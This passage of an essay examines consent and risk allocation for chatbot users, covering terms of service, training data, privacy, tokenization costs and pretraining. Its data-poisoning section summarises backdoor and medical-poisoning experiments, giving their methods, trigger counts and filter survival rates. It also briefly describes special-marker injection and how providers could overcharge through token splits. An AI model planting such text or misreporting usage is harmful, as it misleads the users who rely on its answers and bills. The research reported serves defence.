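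This is a good answer to the idea that unread terms can never bind anyone, but it has limits, some of which Chomanski and Lauwaert state themselves. They defend consent only against the charge that it is uninformed, and leave open whether users are free or competent enough to give it. They don't excuse companies for writing long and difficult policies. They also accept that other considerations, such as serious harm to someone else, can outweigh the right not to know.

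Bodily harm doesn't by itself defeat the argument. One of their own examples is a Jehovah's Witness who asks his doctor to do everything possible but not to tell him whether this includes a transfusion. If a patient can choose not to know something so important to him, a chatbot user can presumably decline to read about the risk of a wrong answer. But skipping the reading becomes less reasonable as the stakes rise, because the reading takes the same amount of time. Ten minutes is a lot to spend on a newspaper website's cookie policy but not much to spend on avoiding two nights in hospital, provided that the reading would actually help.

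The risk to other people is a bigger difficulty. Chomanski and Lauwaert assume that agreeing to a privacy policy seldom does much harm to innocent third parties. That may be true, but people pass on what a chatbot tells them. The subscriber can choose not to know the risks she takes herself, but she can't make that choice for a father who takes the pills on her advice.

The greatest difficulty is that people can decline information only if someone has offered it. In one of the paper's examples, a visitor to the European Parliament's website accepts cookies without reading the cookie policy, which is one click away. The paper compares this to a patient who leaves a sealed envelope unopened, knowing that it describes his treatment. Pandit and colleagues found that none of six leading chatbot services gave any measure of accuracy in its terms. A user who ignores those terms is like that patient,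 except that the terms don't include the error rate for questions about medicines. She hasn't chosen to be ignorant of that figure, because she couldn't have learned it by reading the terms.

So the right not to know can support counting a user's click as acceptance of risks that the provider described and the user chose not to read about, but it can't make the click cover facts the provider withheld.

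### What a click on "I agree" can do

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon begins *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) with someone who is hurrying to finish a project and clicks "Agree" on software terms without reading them. The person later wonders whether they agreed to give Bill Gates half their income.

Scanlon thinks people can give up a right without meaning to, which would rule out one way of reassuring this person. Suppose a gym is closing and tells its members that it will give away anything left in the lockers after 1 April. A member who reads the notice, means to collect his tennis racquet and then forgets can't complain when the gym gives it to charity, because he had a fair opportunity to keep it. Similarly, a climber who signs a gym's waiver while trying to impress a companion may lose his right to complain about an accident, if he should reasonably have understood what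 he was signing. The waiver doesn't cover injuries caused by the gym's negligence.

On this view, a user's click can still count as acceptance even if she didn't read the terms. Whether it counts depends more on what she should reasonably have understood, how much was at stake, and how much it would burden others if such agreements didn't count. An ordinary user should understand that a chatbot sometimes gets things wrong, but she couldn't be expected to guess that the terms required her to hand over half her income. A term that makes her bear the losses from a developer's carelessness seems closer to the income example, particularly when those losses could include a large hospital bill.

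Scanlon had developed the theory in *The Significance of Choice*, lectures he gave in 1986, using the example of a town that has to move hazardous waste. The officials choose a remote site, fence it off, wet the material down, cover the trucks and do the work when few people are about. They also warn everyone to stay indoors. Some chemicals still escape and injure a few people who are unusually sensitive to them. One is a man who never heard about the danger, despite the posters, broadcasts and sound trucks, and went for his usual walk. Another is a woman who heard the warnings, sneaked past the guards and climbed the fence to watch.

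Scanlon thinks the woman has no claim against the town mainly because it did enough to protect her, which included giving her a good opportunity to avoid the danger. He puts less weight on her choice to take the risk, which many people would give as the reason. The man has no claim either, although he chose nothing, because the town had done all that anyone could reasonably ask to protect him.

This helps providers because a loss can fairly stay with someone who never agreed to it, but it also requires a lot of them. The town's signs were only one of its precautions, and they would have counted for much less if the town had left the pit open. Similarly, a provider that relied on a warning under the text box would also need to have taken reasonable care with the data, the training and the safeguards. Scanlon also points out that people know they sometimes choose badly, so it is reasonable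 for them to want some protection from their own mistakes.

Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, considers consent from the perspective of the person who relies on it. A patient, Arnold, might ask a surgeon, Beth, for an operation that he would like but doesn't strictly need. If his consent depended on a private state of mind, Beth could never be sure she had it. She might sensibly refuse to operate, and Arnold would go without the operation. Clear communication therefore has to be enough, even if he secretly has doubts. Similarly, if you tell your flatmate to feel free to borrow your car, you can't complain afterwards that you didn't mean it.

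Bolinger attaches conditions to this. People in the community must generally know what the signal means and be able to avoid giving it without undue burden. The recipient's own evidence must not suggest that the person didn't mean to consent. And if a mistake would be serious and would mainly harm the person consenting, the recipient can't rely on a weak signal when a stronger one is easy to get.

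A click on "I agree" meets the first condition in a general way. Users generally know it means agreeing to some terms, so a user can't escape the subscription fee by saying she didn't mean it. Whether she can avoid clicking depends on how much she needs the service, and someone whose employer requires it may have little choice.

The provider's own evidence is a harder problem, because it has good reason to think that very few users have opened its terms. Bolinger describes a woman who wanders into an auction and raises her hand without knowing that this counts as a bid. The auctioneer can hold her to it unless he can see that she doesn't understand. Similarly, a provider can reasonably take a click as agreement to the sort of terms people expect, but it has much less reason to believe that a user meant to accept an unusual clause, such as one requiring her to cover the company's losses if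 her father sues. It could easily get stronger evidence, for instance by showing a specific warning when someone asks about medicines and having them confirm that they have read it.

Even a perfect signal of consent may not be enough when a person lacks crucial information or is coerced, and Bolinger deliberately sets those cases aside. Her argument explains why secret reservations don't cancel consent, but it doesn't show that consent counts when the person is missing a crucial fact.

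### Five questions to ask about a risk

Scanlon admits that the conditions for a fair choice remain vague until someone fills them in for a particular kind of danger. For the risks of a language model, five questions can do this:

1. Disclosure: did the provider tell users, before they relied on the service, what a reasonable user would want to know about this risk?
2. Understanding: could an ordinary user who made a fair effort grasp what the risk meant for them?
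3. Choice: could users turn down this risk without giving up something they badly needed?
4. Control: could users prevent the harm, or make it less likely, by the way they used the service?
5. Residual risk: would the risk have remained if the developer and provider had taken due care?

None of the sources proposes this test as a whole. The first question comes from *Canterbury* and *Montgomery*, and the next two come from the general theory of informed consent. The second is about what users could understand rather than what they did, because Scanlon and the defenders of the right not to know argue persuasively that people can't cancel an agreement simply by not reading it. The fourth draws on Scanlon's example of the town and reflects a common judgement, which Voorhoeve (2007) describes in *Scanlon on substantive responsibility*, that preventing harms people can't avoid should come before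 preventing those they can. The fifth comes from the difference between an unlucky operation and a careless one. Competence isn't on the list because the test is for adult users who are able to decide, and children would need to be considered separately.

The first three questions test whether a user's consent to a risk is valid. If the answer to any of them is no, the user hasn't accepted that risk, even if she clicked to agree. The last two test whether it is fair for her to bear the loss. Valid consent to a service doesn't cover its builders' carelessness, so they should normally bear any risk that isn't residual. Control matters because it can make a loss partly the user's own doing. A lack of control doesn't automatically shift the loss to someone else, but it leaves the user relying entirely on other people's care.

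A hernia repair shows how the answers fit together. Suppose a surgeon tells her patient that about one person in a hundred has lasting pain after the operation, and that he could safely wait a year. She asks him to explain this back to her, and he does. He is free to wait or to see another surgeon, but he goes ahead. She operates well, but he is left with lasting pain. The answers to the first three questions are yes, so he accepted the risk. He had no control while he was under the anaesthetic, but the pain was a residual risk, and he can fairly be left to bear the loss.

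Now suppose the operation leaves him with an infection because nobody sterilised the instruments. He heard the same explanation and signed the same form, which may have listed infection as a risk. But due care would have prevented this infection, so the hospital should bear the loss.

If the surgeon had operated perfectly but never mentioned lasting pain, the risk would still have been residual, but the patient wouldn't have accepted it. Under the rule in *Canterbury*, the surgeon would have to compensate him if a prudent patient who knew of the risk would have waited.

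Finally, suppose the operation goes well, but the patient ignores clear instructions, lifts a wardrobe the next day and tears the repair. The loss is mainly his, because this was within his control. If the surgeon had also stitched him up badly, he and the surgeon should probably share the loss.

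## Risks from data collection

A developer has to decide where to get a model's training text, what to throw away, how much weight to give each source and language, and whether to add conversations from people who already use the developer's products. These decisions can leave users with false answers, worse answers in some languages, and less privacy, and can expose them to the effects of text that someone planted in the data.

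### From the web to the training data

Most pretraining text usually comes from the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. Such an archive contains both careful medical advice and claims of miracle cures. In pretraining, the model learns to predict both, so it can pick up falsehoods without anybody intending it.

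King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, report that developers admit to having already copied as much English from the web as they could, and that they now also buy licences from publishers. More websites are blocking crawlers. If carefully edited sites are more likely to block them, a developer that doesn't buy licences will end up with less reliable text.

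The developer then filters the data it has collected. In the Dolma 3 process, as Graf and colleagues describe it, software extracts the main text of each page, and a set of rules removes pages that are, for example, too short or too repetitive. A language filter keeps only pages that a program estimates have a more than 65% chance of being in English. This filter would remove an accurate Burmese page about blood pressure tablets. The rule is sensible for a team building an English model, but it leaves a gap for anyone who uses the model in another language.

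Another program scores the remaining pages for quality. Developers typically train it on a stand-in for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the way developers define quality can reflect their own values. A filter trained on encyclopedia articles might discard a forum where people with a rare disease describe side effects in everyday words. Loosening the filter would keep the forum but also let in more false medical claims.

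Developers can also change the proportions of the data, for instance by training a model on textbooks more often than on shopping sites, or by raising the share of a small language. But the first Apertus models covered so many languages that many must still have had a tiny share. Weighting also can't add missing facts. If only three Burmese pages mention that two medicines are dangerous together, repeating them ten times still gives the model only three pages of information, including any mistakes.

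### Planted text

Some people may write false text so that models will learn from it, which researchers call data poisoning. Daniel Alber and colleagues tested this with medical falsehoods in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). They worked with the Pile, a popular training collection. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team is based, they inserted false medical text that an AI had written. One invented study concerned the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. They compared the resulting models with models trained on unaltered data. Clinicians judged the harm in the models' answers without knowing which model had produced them.

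Replacing 0.001% of the training data with planted text made inaccurate answers about 5% more likely, according to Babatunde Carew, who summarised the study for other doctors. If the planted text had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in 26, so the result at this level, the lowest tested, is suggestive but not overwhelming. The technology site TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers at this level contained incorrect information, and that the altered models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the team hadn't targeted. The study used one training dataset, so the figures could differ for another.

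The altered models did about as well as the unaltered ones on standard medical benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), so a developer relying on those scores would not have noticed the alteration. One possible reason is that these tests are mostly multiple-choice, and recognising a right answer in a list is different from writing one. In later experiments on other false facts, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that models sometimes wrote the false statement even though they assigned the true one a higher probability.

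Alber and colleagues measured planted text as a share of the whole. On that basis larger models look harder to poison, because they train on more text. The team projected that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from Meta, would require 40,000 articles. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally received proportionally more text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and behave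 normally otherwise. Researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor.

One hundred documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

This result is worrying because collecting more data doesn't reduce the risk, but it is narrower than it may sound. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic fine-tuning, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. The number 250 also may not apply to false claims, because the rest of the data contains many true statements that contradict a lie about a common medicine but nothing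 that counteracts an unusual trigger phrase.

In both experiments, the researchers put the planted text straight into the training data, but an outsider would have to get it past the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often outsiders could do this by adding text, such as comments, to other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 archived pages. They then put invented comments into copies of such pages and ran the copies through the Dolma 3 process. About 72% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Overall, about 0.13% of attempts would have succeeded.

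The filters removed most of the planted text, but mainly for reasons unrelated to the planting. Pages with their ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. The filters work on whole pages, using features such as language and style, so a false comment under a well-written article can pass along with it.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained without it. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, bringing the figures to 54.0% and 51.3%, at least in a model with only 1.3 billion parameters. Speakers of smaller languages may have less protection, because there is less genuine text in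 their languages to outweigh planted text.

### Whether anyone would notice

Developers can run checks beyond standard benchmarks, but some obvious ones also fail. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales, but police had actually taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. When the researchers asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, 15 of the models' 36 answers included claims of arson arrests, compared with one answer from models trained on neutral text and three from models trained on corrected posts.

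Only seven of the 15 false answers included the number 183, so a developer searching for that number would have missed the other eight. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, which is a large share, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary misinformation has this effect. It is better evidence that a model can repeat a false story without the detail a checker is looking for.

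Asking a model directly about a fact isn't a reliable check either. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities in place of the true ones, then retrained them on the truth. The corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But in a game where a fixed rule used their yes-or-no answers to pick one of eight city cards, the pick was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models given the same retraining without ever learning the falsehoods scored 88.4%. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web.

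Some precautions look more promising. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the articles above them and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Alber and colleagues checked models' answers against a database of established medical relationships, which in a simulation caught 91.9% of the harmful content and missed about one harmful passage in 12. The method can run on ordinary computers and works with any model, so a provider could add it without retraining.

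Users have almost none of these options. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 models with backdoors so that researchers could practise finding them. Investigators in their test don't get the training data or the trigger, but they can still inspect the model's weights and know what sort of bad behaviour to look for. A chatbot subscriber has neither advantage. She can check one answer against another source, but a model with a backdoor may answer her next thousand questions normally.

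None of these experiments shows that planted text has harmed someone using a commercial chatbot. A shortage of Burmese medical writing is more likely than sabotage to explain the answer the subscriber got about her two medicines, but she would have had no way to tell which was the cause.

### Training on users' chats

Users are also a source of training data. King and colleagues compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025, along with related documents. They drew most of their categories from California's consumer privacy law, which all six companies must follow when serving Californians.

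All six companies that King and colleagues studied appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but the others did not. Some kept chats indefinitely. The companies could also train on uploaded files and on health and biometric information from conversations, and four appeared to include children's chats. The researchers examined what the companies disclosed, not what they did, and found that the disclosures often lacked essential information. The rules could also be hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, were spread over at least six documents.

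Pandit and colleagues found much the same in November 2025. Five of the six services they examined stated in their terms that they trained on users' chats unless users opted out. Google's terms didn't mention the practice, but King and colleagues had found it in Google's privacy policy. Paying customers had to opt out too. Anthropic's terms allowed it to train on a conversation if the user clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, even if they had opted out. Someone who clicked thumbs-down on a bad answer about her depression might not realise that this allowed the company to train on what she had written.

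If the only control is an opt-out, the agreement that Anthropic says these users have given may amount to leaving a setting alone.

Users whose chats become training data bear a privacy risk. Suppose a man describes his drinking to a chatbot because he is too embarrassed to tell his doctor. The company may store the conversation for years, during which a data breach could expose it, and a model trained on it might repeat some of the details to a stranger. In return, he and everyone else who uses the model may get a slightly better one.

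Training on chats could be particularly useful for languages with little text on the web, so speakers of those languages might lose the most if nearly everyone opted out. It can also be seen as something users allow in exchange for a free service, though, as Pandit and colleagues point out, that doesn't explain why paying customers have to opt out. These are good reasons to ask users for their chats, but they don't show that users who haven't opted out have consented.

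*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven families of chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025, and reports that many users considered the privacy settings illusory. One Gemini user complained that opting out of training meant losing all chat history, which made the service practically unusable. Another could no longer reach the tool for deleting the data Gemini had gathered about them.

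Reddit users aren't typical of the public, and Li and colleagues didn't check whether the complaints were accurate. Privacy made up only 3.85% of the risks they counted, far behind wrong or unreliable answers. Most people may not mind what happens to their data, or they may rarely see it, since a company can train on a chat without the user noticing, whereas a wrong answer appears on the screen.

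Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that individuals can't give informed consent to having their data used to train a language model. One reason is that researchers were still working out how large the privacy risks were, so nobody could explain them properly. The other is that people's secrets appear in other people's messages. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob then discusses it with Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote would leave her secret in Bob's messages.

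The argument about uncertainty seems too strong. Patients can consent to an experimental drug with uncertain risks if the doctor is honest about the uncertainty, and a provider could be equally honest. The argument about other people's messages is harder to answer. Bob can accept a risk to his own details, but he can't give permission for Alice by changing a setting in his account. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. That rule would exclude private chats and even some public posts, since people often write public posts for a small circle of acquaintances.

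### The five questions for training data

Users have not validly accepted the risks of training on web pages and licensed text. Providers disclose that their models make mistakes, and some publish summaries of their training data, but a reasonable user would also want to know where the data is too sparse for reliable answers. An ordinary person would learn much less about this from a list of websites than from results she could understand, such as how much more often the model gets medical questions wrong in her language than in others.

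She has no choice about this data, because she can't use the model without it. She could switch to another provider, but unless she can compare their error rates, she won't know whether she has reduced the risk. She can limit the harm somewhat by checking important answers, or by asking in English if she speaks it. But these precautions help least when a falsehood is plausible, because she has little reason to check it.

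Some of the risk is residual, because no developer can read hundreds of billions of tokens, and even a careful one could miss 250 bad documents. But the risk from a serious gap in a language the provider offers isn't residual if ordinary testing would have revealed the gap and the provider neither fixed it nor warned anyone. Nor is the risk from planted text that reasonable screening would have caught.

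Users have some choice about whether companies train on their chats. Companies disclose this training, though often in documents few people open. Most users could understand that it happens, but not how likely a particular detail is to resurface. They can refuse only if the company lets them opt out without losing a feature they need. They can also control what they type, although not what others type about them. Careful handling would still leave some risk of a leak, but it would remove the risk from keeping chats longer than necessary.

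A user has accepted the residual risk to her own details if she knows about the setting, could turn it off without losing anything, and leaves it on, but not if she never noticed it. By Bolinger's standard, leaving the setting on is a weak signal of consent, and the provider could easily get a stronger one by asking. Neither kind of user can accept the risk for someone else, such as a friend whose divorce she described.

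## Risks from tokenization

A developer can't easily change a model's list of tokens after training, because the model learns everything in terms of those tokens. The list affects how much people pay and how much text the model can take in at once, and it may also affect how good the answers are.

### How software builds a list of tokens

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression method. It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) demonstrates this on the phrase "she shakes shoes", with underscores for the spaces.

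| Step | Text, divided into tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start with characters | `s h e _ s h a k e s _ s h o e s` | 16 |
| Join `s` and `h` (three times) | `sh e _ sh a k e s _ sh o e s` | 13 |
| Join `_` and `sh` (twice) | `sh e _sh a k e s _sh o e s` | 11 |
| Join `e` and `s` (twice) | `sh e _sh a k es _sh o es` | 9 |

No pair now occurs more than once, so the process stops. With a real collection of text, it would continue until the list reached a size the developer had chosen, such as the roughly 200,000 entries in OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer.

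The finished toy tokenizer splits the five-letter word "shoes" into three tokens, `sh`, `o` and `es`. It splits the Finnish word "hakea" ("to fetch"), which is just as long, into five single letters, because none of its pairs was common enough in the sample to get a token. Adding a few Finnish sentences to a huge English sample would barely help, because a Finnish pair gets a place on the list only if it is more common than the English pairs competing for it.

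Text in other scripts can need even more tokens. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and while an English letter takes one byte, a letter in another script may take three. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's tokenizer needed only one token for the English word "you" but nine for its equivalent in Shan, a language of Myanmar, where the word is written as a consonant with three marks.

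### The token premium

The token premium, *r*, is the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number its English equivalent takes. If each token costs the same, the text costs *r* times as much as its English equivalent. A context window of *N* tokens, the most a model can take in at once, holds only as much text as *N*/*r* tokens would in English.

Suppose a lease takes 40,000 tokens in English, and a tenant has a translation with a premium of 5, so it takes 200,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, reading the translation costs 40 cents instead of 8. A window of 128,000 tokens would hold the whole English lease but only 64% of the translation. If the software cut off the rest, the tenant could get a confident summary from a model that never received the last third of the lease.

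Petrov and colleagues were the first to measure the premium across a wide range of languages, using human translations of about 2,000 sentences into 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, even the languages closest to English took about 50% more tokens than English. Burmese took 11.7 times as many tokens as English, and Shan took 15 times as many.

OpenAI's next tokenizer, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024, has a token list twice as long and lowered most premiums. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares the two tokenizers on Indian languages. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compares them on 31 languages, using translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

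| Language | GPT-4's tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | Câmara |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | Câmara |
| Shan | 15.33 | 8.10 | Churchill and Skiena |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | Arimbur and colleagues |

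The exact figures depend on the text. Churchill and Skiena report a premium of 1.50 for Vietnamese on GPT-4o's tokenizer using general sentences, while Câmara reports 3.56 using the Declaration. Câmara also founded a company that develops language models, and Arimbur and colleagues designed their own tokenizer, so both have an interest in showing that existing tokenizers do badly. But OpenAI's tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

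A language's script doesn't fully explain its tokenization premium. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports that Yoruba had the highest GPT-4o premium of the languages tested, even though it uses the Latin alphabet. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) reports that French takes 31% to 58% more tokens than English on seven tokenizers in current use, even though there is plenty of French text online.

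Serval also tested how much of the premium comes from the developer's choice of sample text. The experiment varied only the share of French, keeping the method, the length of the list and the amount of text the same. Raising that share from zero to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it to 75% reduced French tokens by only another 2.3% and made English text 3.8% longer. So a modest share of a language brings most of the benefit, at least with two languages, though a commercial tokenizer has to cover dozens, along with computer code.

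Some of the gap would remain whatever the developer did. The French translations in Serval's main comparison had 18% more characters than the English originals. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) covers differences that appear even between tokenizers trained on one language each, where languages don't share a vocabulary.

### Billing by the token

Token prices mainly affect businesses that build products on a model, since chatbot subscribers usually pay a flat fee. However, these businesses may pass the cost on to their customers, and subscriptions can limit usage by tokens. In a hypothetical example from Arimbur and colleagues, a customer service bot that handled 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 56,600 rupees in English and 283,600 in Odia.

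Long conversations can widen the cost gap between languages, because many services resend the whole history with each new message. Google charged $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the input was 200,000 tokens or fewer, and $4 for longer inputs. In Serval's simulation, a French conversation reached the higher price at its 29th turn and an English one at its 41st. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although French used only 1.41 times as many tokens.

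A customer also has to trust the provider's token count, because the customer sees only the text. When billing is by the token, the provider earns more by reporting more tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question with "Damascus", generated as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

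Someone who has the tokenizer can count the tokens in the visible answer, but a mismatch with the bill wouldn't prove overcharging, because a model can sometimes split text in an unusual way. Artola Velasco and colleagues considered making providers publish the probabilities behind each token, so that customers could challenge unlikely splits. They then wrote a program to look for splits with more tokens that would still seem plausible. With a small open model, a provider using the program could have overcharged customers by up to 11.2% at the loosest setting they tried, and by 0.28% at the strictest. The experiment shows that a dishonest provider could do this, but it gives no evidence that any provider has.

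Charges for hidden reasoning are harder to check. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a provider can charge for these steps without showing them. If a bill lists 5,000 output tokens and the visible answer contains 600, the customer has to trust the provider about the other 4,400. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite work by Sun and others on auditing whether providers pad these hidden steps, but a customer can't do this with a token counter.

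They propose charging by the character instead, which would remove the reward for misreporting splits, though not for making answers longer. It would also change who pays for a poor tokenizer. Petrov and colleagues measured Burmese text that took 11.7 times as many tokens as English, but it has only 1.24 times as many characters. At a uniform price per character, a Burmese speaker would pay 24% more than an English speaker, and the provider would bear the rest of the extra computing cost. That seems fairer, since only the developer can improve the tokenizer, but it could give providers a reason to neglect languages on which they lose money.

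### When the tokenizer changes

A new tokenizer can also make the same text count as more tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the model's new tokenizer would turn the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. The price per token stayed the same. Anthropic's documentation lists an increase of roughly 30% for later models that share this tokenizer, including Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, an allowance of a million tokens covers about 77% as much text as before.

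In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran the same instructions through the old and new tokenizers and got 5,039 and 7,335 tokens, a ratio of 1.46, which is above Anthropic's range. The ratio for a long PDF was only 1.08, so the effect varies a lot. OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to many different models, looked at what people paid after switching. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) reports that costs rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts.

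Anthropic says the new tokenizer improves how the model processes text, and that the model used tokens more efficiently overall in an internal coding test. A customer might get better value despite the higher token count. Anthropic also announced the change and gave a ratio, which is more than providers do for some other changes to a running service. But a customer who checked only the price list would have seen no increase.

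### Effects on the answers

The number of tokens directly affects quality in some ways. An input with more tokens takes longer to process, and Petrov and colleagues found that the same content can take twice as long in some languages as in English. The token count is also why a third of the tenant's lease was missing.

Splitting words into more pieces may also make a model less accurate, but this is harder to show. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for poorer results. Serval cites a study of 16 African languages by Lundin and others, in which accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. Both findings are correlations. When a language has little text online, both the tokenizer and the model have little to learn from, so its words could be split into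 more pieces and its answers could be poor without one causing the other.

The tokenizer probably has some causal effect on how well a model performs, since Câmara cites earlier work by Rust and others in which it explained part of the gap between multilingual and single-language models. However, Arimbur and colleagues cite research by Schmidt and others showing that using fewer tokens for the same text does not by itself make a model better.

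Tokenization may also contribute to arithmetic errors. A tokenizer might split 1250 into "125" and "0", which obscures the place value of each digit. Willison writes that a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helps explain models' confusion over arithmetic by the way they split text. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence. Serval designed a tokenizer that groups digits in threes and warns that this may harm arithmetic and still needs testing.

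The best evidence that tokenizers can cause failures comes from glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that trigger odd behaviour. In 2023, people found that GPT-4 could not repeat the string " davidjl" and wrote things like "jndl" instead. The string had its own token, possibly because a Reddit user with a similar name had posted more than 163,000 times in a forum devoted to counting. The likely explanation is that the string was common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model, so the model never learned what the token stood for. Nobody ran a controlled experiment in this case, but it is hard to see what else would make a model fail on one short string.

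Another risk comes from the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Karpathy warned in 2024 that some software converts typed text that looks like a marker into a real one, which can break the conversation or create a security hole. This is a fault in the software, and developers can prevent it by processing users' text separately from the markers.

The tokenizer is therefore a possible but unproven cause in the medicines case. Sparse Burmese training data could have led to the same answer even if the tokenizer had kept the drug names whole.

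### What a token counter can settle

Of the five stages, tokenization looks like the easiest for users to check. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* describes its free program for splitting text into tokens. Anthropic keeps its tokenizer private but offers a token-counting service. Anthropic's *Token counting is in beta* says the result "should be considered an estimate". Câmara lists the token premium among the tests that buyers can run without access to a model's inner workings, but users have no comparable way to check training data.

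This is true of a text's length but of little else. The counters are tools for programmers, and few subscribers would know to look for them. Even experts can't always tell which tokenizer a model uses. When Willison updated a counting tool in 2026, OpenAI had not confirmed which tokenizer GPT-6 used, and the best evidence was an outsider's test in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 models gave identical counts on 31 texts. A counter also can't show how many hidden tokens a model wrote, or whether the way the text was split made an answer worse.

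Providers disclose prices reasonably well, and Anthropic did the same for a change of tokenizer. The figures for how many extra tokens particular languages need come from outside researchers. Users would understand these figures if providers published them, because anyone can grasp that a question in Odia uses up an allowance five times as fast. Nobody yet knows how splitting Odia text this way affects the accuracy of the answers.

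In principle, users have some choice. The Indian company Sarvam AI's tokenizer has a premium of 1.43 for Odia, compared with 5.01 for GPT-4o's, and Sarvam also charges far less. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that running the example customer service bot in Odia would cost about 5,100 rupees a month on Sarvam's model. However, they didn't compare the quality of the answers, and users who need a particular model also have to use its tokenizer.

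Users have limited control over how many tokens their text takes, and a different tokenizer can remove that control. They can write in English if they know it, or spell their own language in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, using Latin letters cut the token count for Indian languages to between a quarter and about half of what it was. With GPT-4o's, it makes little difference for most of them, and with Sarvam's newer tokenizer it usually increases the count.

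Some of the risk would remain whatever the developer did, because languages differ in length and no list of tokens can suit them all equally. A premium of 5 for a language that another developer handles at 1.43 is much harder to excuse, although a developer might reasonably give the space in its list to other languages if it disclosed that choice. Correcting the problem later is difficult. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to an existing tokenizer, the premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

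A user who knows that a model costs more to use in her language, and who could use another service, has accepted the extra expense, but not charges for hidden tokens she can't count or a loss of accuracy that nobody has measured for her.

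## Risks from pretraining

A pretrained model can predict text very well and still write plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. It can also repeat passages of its training text without any sign that it is quoting, and it can fail in ways its developer never thought to look for.

### Why a good predictor writes falsehoods

Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 90% and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Over a huge collection of text, a model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text, regardless of whether the text is true.

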